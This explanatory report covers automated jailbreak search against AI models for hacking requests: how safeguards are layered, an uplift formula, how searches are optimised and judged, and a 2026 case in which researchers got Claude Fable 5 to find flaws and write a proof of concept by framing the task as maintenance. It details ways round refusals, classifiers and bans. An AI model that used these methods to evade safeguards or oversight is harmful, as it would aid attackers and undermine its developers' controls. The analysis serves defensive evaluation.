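# Automated jailbreak search and cybersecurity: what attackers and defenders stand to gain

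## Refusals, jailbreaks and uplift: the background

"Find the flaw in this code" is an ordinary request to a large language model, an AI system that writes text and computer code in response to a typed prompt. A programmer may send it to fix a payment app before releasing it, and a thief with a copy of the code can send the same words to exploit the flaw before she fixes it. The correct answer is the same for both, and the wording doesn't show which of them sent the request.

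The companies that develop the most capable models therefore train them to refuse some security requests and add further safeguards. In automated jailbreak search, software tries to get past these safeguards by generating many wordings of a refused request, testing them on the model and selecting among the results until one wording gets an answer. Attackers can use this method to get help, while developers use it on their own models to find weaknesses before attackers do. The benefit to either side depends equally on how well the safeguards hold and how useful the blocked answers are.

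### Dual use

Security specialists call a capability dual use when it serves both defence and attack, as much of what a model can do in cybersecurity does. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI agents able to find unknown flaws in critical software benefit society when responsible defenders control them, but pose significant risks in malicious hands.

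Developers therefore cannot block the whole subject and have to decide which requests within it to block. Anthropic published its rules for Claude Fable 5 when it returned the model to service after a shutdown in 2026. The company aims to block everything in a "prohibited" class, such as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). It also blocks a "high-risk dual use" class, which includes writing working attacks on known flaws. Security professionals do this daily with their clients' permission, but Anthropic expects to keep blocking it "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". It allows many requests in a lower-risk class and does not intend to block plainly defensive work, such as repairing a known flaw.

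A request to "find the flaw in this code" can fall on either side of these lines. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, but wants to block it from finding flaws they cannot. The rule is awkward to enforce because nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is before looking for it.

### The layers of a target system

When members of the public send a request, it goes to a target system, meaning the model together with all its safeguards. Some of those safeguards are added during the model's training, and others run only after the user has the answer.

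The first safeguard is refusal training, which changes the model itself. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses, including refusals to write ransomware, and then reward the responses that human raters or a second AI system prefer. Some also train it to explain how a kind of flaw arises and how to prevent it, while leaving out attack instructions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), safety training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, so an unusual prompt may still bring them out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the answers to the other 8.5% may have been useless to an attacker, but the share is large enough that a developer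 would want further safeguards.

That something is usually a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some classifiers are general language models working from written instructions. Others are trained on thousands of labelled examples. A third kind uses the main model's internal signals while it composes an answer, which takes much less computing power. All of them have trouble identifying intent. According to the Forum's report, good screening in cybersecurity often needs context, such as who is asking and what system the request concerns, and the prompt may contain neither. Anthropic addresses this with a "safety margin", which means the classifier blocks requests unless they look clearly safe. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models. A larger margin blocks more harmful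 requests like the thief's, but it also produces more false refusals for people like the programmer with the payment app.

Account checks supply some of the missing context. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI reviews applicants and gives approved defenders fuller help. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, each approval covers one authorised person or service on a particular project and model, and proof of identity alone does not give access to the company's specialist cyber models. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Vetting is imperfect because applicants can forge credentials, honest employees change jobs, some insiders are dishonest, and a small organisation may lack the staff to meet the requirements.

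Monitoring after the fact looks for patterns that no single prompt reveals, such as a user repeatedly asking about ever more specific attack methods. When suspicious activity passes a set level, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access. It can do this for a single user, after human review and warnings, if the customer has given each of its users a separate identifier. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. SC Media reported that OpenAI has also banned accounts belonging to threat groups, some of them state-sponsored. Monitoring cannot take back an answer that has already been sent. It is especially relevant to prompt search, though, because a search sends a long run of refused or borderline requests, which is a pattern monitoring can look for.

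Developers call this layering defence in depth. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), if one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. Layers add less protection when they fail on the same prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training misses one harmful request in ten and the classifier also misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one request in a hundred gets past both, but if the same odd wordings defeat both, one in ten does and the second layer adds nothing. Testing the whole target system is therefore a better guide to an attacker's prospects than testing its parts separately.

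### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak uses prompting, rather than a break-in, to make a target system give help its safeguards were meant to withhold. In *Explained*, Kumari relays Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, which depend on what the model can do and access. A jailbroken agent with access to customer records can do harm directly, whereas a jailbroken chatbot with no connection to other systems only produces text.

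Jailbreaks also differ in reach. One may work for a single request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, though evaluators define the term differently. The security nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* uses a looser definition, under which the jailbreak must work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. Two evaluators could therefore test the same system and truthfully report different numbers of universal jailbreaks. Reach matters to an attacker mainly because it lets him pay for the search once and use the result at every step of an operation.

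### The stages of a cyber operation

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps. The attacker finds a flaw in the target's systems, writes an exploit (code or input that uses the flaw to gain some control), gets in, spreads from the first machine to the ones that matter, and then steals data or does damage. Real operations skip and repeat steps. For example, an attacker who has bought a working password can get in without an exploit.

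The chain shows where a model's help would matter to an attacker. The Forum's report advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop attackers, and to concentrate their safeguards there. An attacker who has a list of flaws but cannot exploit any of them gains little from a longer list. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents for several steps in the chain, from scouting targets to stealing data. His testimony establishes that attackers use the models, but not how much worse they would have done without them.

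Anthropic's categories roughly follow the chain. Finding flaws, the first step, is partly allowed, and it is the step at which attackers and defenders want exactly the same thing. Writing exploits, getting in and spreading are high-risk dual use. Theft and sabotage, at the end of the chain, are prohibited.

### Uplift and its three factors

Whether a jailbreak helps an attacker is a question about a difference. Uplift is the rise in what a person can achieve with a tool, compared with the best alternative open to that person:

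uplift = chance of success with the tool − chance of success with the best alternative

In a hypothetical example, an attacker would succeed at a task 20% of the time using search engines, public hacking tools and models that anyone can download, and 32% of the time using a jailbroken model. The jailbroken model's uplift is 12 percentage points, because the attacker would have succeeded 20% of the time without it. Researchers can estimate uplift with a controlled trial, in which one group works with the AI system and a comparable group works with existing resources.

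Both terms of the subtraction can change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that moment, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The result also varies from person to person, since a novice and a government hacking team have different alternatives.

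For prompt search, the uplift splits into three factors:

- *s*, the chance that the search finds a working prompt within the attacker's budget of money, time and accounts;
- *u*, the usefulness of the answers which that prompt unlocks, taken here as the chance that they are good enough to act on;
- *a*, the advantage of those answers, meaning the amount by which they raise the attacker's chance of success above what other tools would give.

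Write *b* for the chance of success with the other tools. With probability *s* × *u* the attacker ends up with usable answers and succeeds with chance *b* + *a*. Otherwise he falls back on the other tools and succeeds with chance *b*. His overall chance is *su*(*b* + *a*) + (1 − *su*)*b*, which simplifies to *b* + *sua*. Subtracting *b* leaves

uplift from prompt search = *s* × *u* × *a*

Because the factors multiply, a value near zero for any of them makes the whole small. All the numbers in this table are invented.

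| Situation | *s* | *u* | *a* | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards, good answers, poor alternatives | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 12 points |
| The search almost never succeeds | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 points |
| The answers are nearly always unusable | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.24 points |
| Other tools are almost as good | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.2 points |

The third row is more plausible than it may seem. Anthropic points out that when only some of a model's outputs work, the attacker can't pick them out without the expertise he hoped the model would supply. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives an example of the fourth. Jailbreaking a model to knock a website offline does little for an attacker who can buy that service on the black market or get it from a model with fewer safeguards.

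The formula has at least two limitations. It leaves out the consequences of a failed search for the attacker, who may lose money and accounts and may alert the developer. It is also easy to misapply by multiplying figures that come from different requests. Developers presumably guard the most dangerous requests hardest, so *s* is likely to be low where *a* is high. Someone who measures *s* on easy requests and *a* on hard ones will overstate the uplift.

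A small uplift per attempt adds up over many attempts. An uplift of 0.2 percentage points means 20 more successful attacks in 10,000 attempts. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, *s* jumps towards 1 for everyone who reads it until the developer fixes the system. The Forum's report leaves open how to weigh a little help to many novices against a lot of help to one capable group.

### Capability thresholds

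Safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users, so developers do not apply the strictest ones to every model. Instead, they set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which their own policies require more testing or stronger protection. The Forum's report explains that the computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk is what matters but nobody can estimate it reliably. Ability became the usual yardstick because it is a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to estimate than risk.

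Two thresholds recur among the Forum's six members, though the wording varies. A model reaches the first when it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The first is an uplift test, and Amazon's version explicitly requires "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools. Each company judges for itself how much uplift counts as "material" or "significant".

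OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can plan and execute a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

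Astra was the first model OpenAI applied the stricter rule to. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, so it paused the work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Expert-led tests had resolved the question by 1 September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model on 3 September and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

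OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the threshold, and in November it put the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on general sale after rating both Critical. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* compared their abilities to those of a specialist model that OpenAI had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier, and concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That conclusion is too hasty, because OpenAI sells the models to the public with safeguards on, and an attacker has the same tools only if he can get past them. But OpenAI's account of the release, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. In thezvi's reading, the adjustment only partly made up for the decline.

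## How automated prompt search is applied to cybersecurity requests

OpenAI had to test its GPT-6.2 models against attempted jailbreaks to learn that they resisted jailbreaks less well. A person can write such attempts by hand, one variation after another. Automated search runs the same process in a loop, using the score for each answer to help choose the next attempt.

### The search as an optimisation problem

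The searcher starts with a set of harmful requests, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and looks for one wording *w* that can carry any of them. Write *T*(*w*, *x*) for the answer the target system gives when *w* carries request *x*. Write *J*(*x*, *y*) for the score the judge gives to answer *y*, from 0 for no harmful help to 1 for everything *x* asked for. The problem is then to

choose *w* to maximise (1/*n*) × [*J*(*x*₁, *T*(*w*, *x*₁)) + … + *J*(*x*ₙ, *T*(*w*, *x*ₙ))], sending at most *Q* queries

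The searcher wants the wording with the highest average score over the whole set and has a fixed number of tries to find it. Because models' answers are partly random, a model can refuse a prompt once and help with the same prompt the next time. The searcher is therefore maximising an expected score, which has to be estimated from a limited sample.

When the search uses a single request, the best wording may be a narrow jailbreak. A larger set of requests favours universal jailbreaks, but testing each candidate then uses more of the search budget. A wording that wins on one set will usually look better there than on new requests, so a careful searcher tests the winners on requests that played no part in choosing them.

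An attacker needs only one good prompt from the search, while a developer wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines the problem as finding a set of prompts, with a limit on their number and separate scores for several kinds of threat.

### Proposer, target, judge and selection rule

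The proposer is whatever produces the candidate prompts, and it can be very simple. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), describes a collection of 67 known techniques that combine into more than 100 million valid candidates. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) put together another 500 by hand.

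*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more elaborate proposer of the same name, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI rewarded it for each valid failure it caused and rewarded the defending models for resisting. GPT-Red can send a draft to the defender, read the result and revise before submitting a final version. Revising seems to matter a good deal. In a separate experiment, an attacker without this training did better by revising in sequence than by making the same number of unconnected attempts. That attacker was trying to make a model break a developer's instruction, so the size of the advantage may differ for hacking requests.

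An automated search can target the model alone or the whole system with its filters, and a prompt that works on the model alone may fail on the whole system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that filters may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, in which case a second layer adds little. A search against the whole system makes this worse because it keeps only the prompts that get past every layer, so it concentrates on the weaknesses the layers share.

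Researchers disagree about how the judge should score answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six ways of defining harm across 76 red-teaming studies, including human annotators, safety classifiers and a study's own definitions. The same search can select different prompts depending on the judge. It also tends to find the judge's mistakes, because an answer that the judge wrongly scores as harmful raises the average as much as a real success does.

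Timm and colleagues had 72 requests for each domain. Testing all 1,500 candidates on the 72 hacking requests would have taken 108,000 answers per model, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each candidate on eight hacking requests, which took 12,000 answers, and kept those that succeeded on at least four. The remaining candidates had to succeed on half of 24 new requests, and those that did were tested on all 72, where they had to succeed on 75%.

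The first screen uses only eight requests, so it takes little compute but gives noisy results. If we treat those requests as random draws, a prompt that works on 75% of hacking requests overall has about a 97% chance of passing, so the screen loses few good prompts. A prompt that works on only 25% still has an 11% chance of passing. The later rounds are meant to remove weak prompts that pass by chance.

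### What the searcher can see

NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the model. A "white-box" attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to a prompt affects the output. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can get it for an open-weight model by downloading the parameters. A "black-box" attacker can only send prompts and read what comes back. In intermediate cases, the attacker also gets extra information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. OpenAI sometimes shows GPT-Red these probabilities along with a full record of what the defender did, which is more than a member of the public would get.

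If a model answers a prompt, even a black-box searcher can have a judge score the answer, then use the scores to rank failed attempts and build on the better ones. If a filter stops the request, the searcher learns only that it was blocked and has no score for ranking it against other blocked prompts. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report that a search can succeed with only this yes-or-no signal, though it sets off many flags. They advise developers to monitor requests in batches as well as individually.

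The main families of method differ in how much they need to see:

- Gradient-guided search, which became prominent in 2023, uses the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would make compliance more likely.
- Rewriting by a second model, also established before 2025, has one language model revise the prompt in light of the target's answers and the judge's scores, and GPT-Red is a recent and much larger version of it.
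- Recombination assembles candidates from techniques that people have already published or shared, as Timm and colleagues did.

According to Wallace and colleagues, the older optimisation methods often need white-box access or many queries, and are hard to transfer to new models. That probably explains part of the shift towards using language models to propose prompts.

Timm and colleagues also distinguish static from dynamic search. A dynamic search adapts its candidates to the target's responses, while a static search leaves them unchanged. Their test was static because dynamic methods cost too much to run across so many candidates and requests. A model that did well in it resisted a fixed set of familiar attacks, but could still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) suggests that this difference is important, since both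 models resisted most automated attacks, but adaptive methods accounted for most of the attacks that succeeded.

### Drift to harmless requests

The same loop also runs on requests about explosives or fraud, but hacking requests make one failure of the search especially likely.

Suppose an attacker asks a model for a working exploit against a flaw in a particular mail server. The model refuses, so an automated search tries rewording the request. Some rewordings also ask for slightly less, and these get fuller answers. After enough rounds, the leading prompt produces three fluent pages on how flaws of this type arise, which is information found in any textbook. A careless judge gives the answer a high score because it is long and about hacking, and the search records a jailbreak even though the attacker still has no exploit.

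This drift happens without being programmed, because safeguards let harmless requests through more readily than harmful ones. A search that keeps whatever scores well will therefore move towards harmless versions unless the judge penalises them. *J*(*x*, *y*) includes *x* because the judge has to compare the answer with the original request rather than the reworded one.

Drift is easy in cybersecurity because most harmful requests resemble a legitimate one that uses the same vocabulary. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a model should decide whether to refuse based on the technical substance of a request, including how much it would contribute to an attack and how much it would help defenders, rather than on the user's stated intent. Their advice concerns refusals, but it also suggests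 a test for drift. If a reworded prompt changes only the stated purpose and still gets the technical content that *x* asked for, a safeguard has failed. If the technical content has changed, the safeguard may have worked as its developer wanted.

Timm and colleagues tried to prevent drift partly through their choice of requests. Half of the requests are technically specific and harmful in themselves, with no statement of bad intent that a rewording could drop. Two outside experts rated each of these, including on whether someone could make it sound benign without changing its substance. The automated judge scored each answer separately for compliance, relevance to the original goal and the share of expected harmful content it contained, and an answer had to pass all three to count as a success.

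The people who checked that judge followed a stricter written rule. They marked an attempt as a failure if the jailbreak had distorted the goal, for example by simplifying it too much, or if the answer was harmful but off target, such as a page for stealing passwords in reply to a request for a program that floods a website with traffic. The second condition is debatable, because a developer would surely want to know that its model had written the password page.

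Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar standard in *JailMeter*, their evaluation method, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is complete and keeps the original malicious intent. Jailbreaks often cause a model to add irrelevant material around its answer, which misleads other models acting as judges, so JailMeter removes this material before judging the rest.

A search can also stay on topic and still produce a false success. If the prompt already contains the harmful material and asks only for a translation, the output looks harmful on any scale, but the attacker learns nothing. Wallace and colleagues reject such attempts during training, along with prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

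Defenders can also run into trouble when they optimise against a score. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used prompt search to build training material for a safer coding model. When they rewarded the model for writing code without security flaws, it could earn the reward by writing no code. They therefore gave full reward only for secure answers that contained code, and 80% of it for refusals without code.

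### Running the code

The answer to a hacking request is often a program, which a tester can run on an isolated computer, or sandbox, to see whether it works. An answer about a dangerous biological virus has to be judged by opinion, because nobody will make the virus to test it. In principle, being able to run the program settles much of the argument about drift, since a fluent textbook passage would fail this test.

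Evaluators have so far used programs to check only some of a model's answers. For ordinary programming tasks, Liu and colleagues ran their model's code against test cases in a sandbox, and they checked its security with Amazon's CodeGuru, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw. To decide whether an answer would help an attacker, they had a language model judge it against written criteria. Wallace and colleagues did much the same, using a program to check whether a model had given away a secret PIN, but a rubric for jailbreaks that measures how close an answer comes to the most harmful answer possible.

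Testing an exploit properly requires a machine with the right flaw, set up separately for each request. Ready-made setups usually come from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), staged exercises in which the hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden token, but CTFs cover only some of what attackers do. Many harmful requests, such as asking for help choosing which company to attack, don't produce code at all. A pass-or-fail test also gives the search little guidance, because a program that nearly works scores zero, the same as nonsense. It would be sensible to steer the search with a rubric and run the code only for the leading candidates.

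In the uplift formula, a successful run is evidence about *u*, the usefulness of the answers, but not about *a*, their advantage over other tools. Timm and colleagues did not assess the accuracy of the answers or the uplift from them, so their results are mainly evidence about *s*, the chance of finding a working prompt.

### Ten steps in a row

An attacker carrying out an operation needs more than one answer from the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies gave this as the reason for studying universal jailbreaks. They let a user carry out harmful processes that take many interactions with the model, which matters much more than getting a single shocking answer.

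Suppose a prompt just reaches FAR.AI's threshold and works on 75% of requests, and an operation needs ten answers. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%

Now let the attacker try each step a second time if the first attempt fails. A step then fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time, and the chance of getting all ten is

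(1 − 0.25²)¹⁰ = 0.9375¹⁰ ≈ 0.52, or about 52%

One retry per step thus multiplies the chance of success by more than nine. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Share of requests on which the prompt works | All ten steps, no retry | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 26% |
| 75% | 5.6% | 52% | 85% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |

A defender would feel much safer after reading only the "no retry" column than after reading only the next one. But both columns depend on the assumption that the steps are independent, and real steps are not.

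One reason is that the 75% is an average over different requests, so it is a poor guide to what happens when someone repeats the same request. If the target system always refuses the same quarter of requests, retrying doesn't help and the chance stays at 5.6%. If refusals are largely random, the 52% is about right. The true chance is probably between these two figures, and evaluators could estimate it by sending each request several times and reporting the results for each one.

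Failures also cluster because developers guard some steps more heavily than others. An operation that needs several exploits may fail at each of them, while one that starts from a stolen password avoids them all. If each of ten steps has a 75% chance of success and none can be retried, the chance of completing all ten can be anywhere from zero to 75%. It is 75% if one factor, such as whether a classifier recognises the jailbreak, determines the outcome of every step, and zero if every operation contains at least one request that the system refuses.

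Earlier steps can affect later ones. A model that has already helped may be more likely to continue, or the accumulated conversation may reveal the user's purpose. Timm and colleagues advise developers to have filters read the conversation history, because a user can spread harmful intent over several messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 models, and success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. Attacks over several turns succeeded far more often against Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, by more than 54 points, but less often against three Amazon models. Cisco sells security products, and its test measured persistence rather than a ten-step operation. Still, differences in both directions are hard to reconcile with the idea that each message has an independent chance of success.

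The calculation also ignores that an attacker can turn to another tool or another company's model when a step is refused. But a retry helps only if he can tell that the first attempt failed. He will notice a refusal, but he may not discover that a piece of advice was subtly wrong until several steps later. Measuring these effects would require letting a jailbroken model attempt whole operations in a staged network. Timm and colleagues sent single messages with at most a scripted follow-up, so their 75% threshold can't be converted into a probability of completing an attack.

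### Limits on the number of tries

The budget *Q* in the formula depends partly on money, and FAR.AI estimates that the cost differs more than a hundredfold between models. For an outsider searching on a live service, the developer may step in before the money runs out. NIST lists several measures that shrink the budget: banning users who appear malicious, verifying identities, capping the number of queries and returning less information with each answer. It adds that such restrictions can also hinder legitimate uses.

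As a rough example, suppose a search needs 2,000 tries, the system blocks 1,800 of them, and the developer closes an account after 30 blocks. The search uses up 60 accounts. Opening that many is a nuisance if each requires only an email address, but it may be prohibitive if each requires a verified identity. Accounts approved for fuller cybersecurity help are the most valuable and the hardest to replace.

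The numbers could easily be less favourable to the defender. Professionals who test clients' systems also send many borderline requests, so a developer that bans quickly will lose some of these customers. An attacker may also search on an open-weight model, where nobody can ban him, and try only the prompts that work there on the real target. NIST notes that such prompts sometimes work on other models. But when Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had tailored to one of nine models and tried them on the other eight, many lost their effect.

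Bans also mean that a developer's tests can overstate what an outsider could achieve. The developer's own testers can keep searching after thousands of blocked requests, while an outsider might be banned before finding a prompt that works. If evaluators report the number of blocked attempts along with the success rate, readers can judge how large this difference is.

### Prompt injection

News reports often group jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read. In the form most relevant here, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. He might hide an instruction in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant reads it and forwards her private files. The victim is usually the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the victim is someone outside the conversation.

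When a planted email tells a model to forward files, the model can resist without deciding whether forwarding them is harmful, because it only needs to recognise that the instruction did not come from its user. Developers train models to rank instructions by source for this purpose. Ranking by source doesn't settle a request for an exploit that comes from the user, so the model or its filters have to judge the content.

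The same search loop works for jailbreaks and prompt injection, but each needs a different judge. For prompt injection, the judge checks whether the assistant carried out the planted instruction, which a program can often confirm. GPT-Red trained on both kinds of attack, but its main results concern prompt injection. In one exercise modelled on a public competition, its indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. This figure measures how well GPT-5.6 protects its users from other people's instructions, not how often it refuses to help its own users hack.

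## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown and three views of what was at stake

In June 2026, a jailbreak that seems to have involved no automated search took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. US officials called the jailbreak a threat to national security, Anthropic called it narrow and minor, and the one outside expert known to have read the evidence said it was not a bypass at all.

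### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it gave Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, a small group of vetted organisations that use it to defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

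Anthropic had some reason to think this would be hard. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, US and UK government bodies, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had also told the US government about the planned release several times, and the government did not object.

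On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to its models and belongs to Project Glasswing. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon ran the test. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Amazon would not discuss it.

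The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no detail beyond the words "national security threat". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Politico reported, and Nolan also relays, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

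The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It was issued under export-control powers and barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 pm, Fable's users had lost access. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

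Both accounts of Friday may be true, because officials could have pressed Anthropic for hours without handing over the evidence. Anthropic says the government had given it only "verbal evidence" by the time of the order. Neither side disputes that the company kept Fable running until the order came.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic obtained a report that it believed was the basis of the order and privately gave a copy to Katie Moussouris. She had founded the security firm Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first programme for paying outsiders to report flaws. Her post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the fullest outside account. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (Anthropic's next tier down) open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request for a security review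 but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance.

The help included finding several flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one, which security specialists call a proof of concept. Defenders use proofs of concept to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works, but attackers can also use them as a starting point for a working attack. Amazon's concerns centred on proofs of concept, according to unnamed people familiar with them who spoke to Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

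Anthropic's first statement made the finding look smaller than its later one did. On 12 June the company described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the exploit demonstration, which appeared in its 30 June account. "Previously known" is also hard to reconcile with Moussouris's description, since nobody outside Amazon could have known about the planted flaws. Planted flaws are probably easier to find than the obscure ones that worry governments, so the correction doesn't make the finding grave, but it is a reason to read the company's first account with some care.

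None of the accounts describes automated search, in which a program generates and scores wordings. Moussouris wrote that the researchers turned the model's output into test scripts through a "multistep and manual process". The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her as saying that they had used prompts in a "multistage process". If people did this by hand, the episode is poor evidence of what automated search can achieve, but it suggests that this gap took little searching to find.

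### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results on models that were still on the market. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws as Fable. It also names eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, that it says produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable. In terms of the uplift formula, Anthropic was arguing that *a*, the advantage over other tools, was about zero.

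The company ran these tests itself while its flagship product was off the market. Its post doesn't give the number of attempts for each model, so models that "could identify" the same flaw may differ greatly in reliability. Suppose Fable finds a flaw in nine runs out of ten and a weaker model finds it in one out of ten. Both can find it, but the weaker model needs 22 runs to reach the same 90% chance, because 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. If a program can check each result, the extra runs take little effort and the two models are nearly equivalent. If an expert has to sort real flaws from false alarms by hand, the attacker would much rather have Fable.

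The choice of flaws also limits the comparison. Anthropic tested the other models on Amazon's findings, which came from known and planted flaws. Similar results on those flaws don't establish that the models would perform similarly on harder ones.

Outsiders have checked only parts of Anthropic's account. Moussouris read the report and judged the behaviour to be normal defensive work, but her post does not describe rerunning anything on other models. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested Fable's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong", but that judgment does not cover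 the comparison with weaker models.

Anthropic's comparison is probably right about what it covers. Amazon has the report and could easily repeat the tests, and its cloud division later praised Anthropic's transparency without contesting the result. But Amazon also earns money from selling Fable, so the lack of objection is only weak confirmation.

### The suspected Chinese access

On 13 June the news site Semafor published a second explanation for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The evidence for this is very weak. The report relies on one unnamed person, and Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how it had done so and how the White House had found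 out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

Nolan's summary of Semafor's reporting went further than the original, stating that the government suspected the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Albergotti wrote only that a group had accessed Mythos, which Anthropic offered to vetted partners with fewer safeguards than Fable. Someone who reached Mythos through a partner's account would not have needed a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that unauthorised outsiders had already reached the restricted model in April using information from a data breach. If something similar happened in June, the problem was access control, and a better classifier on Fable would not have helped.

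### The return to service

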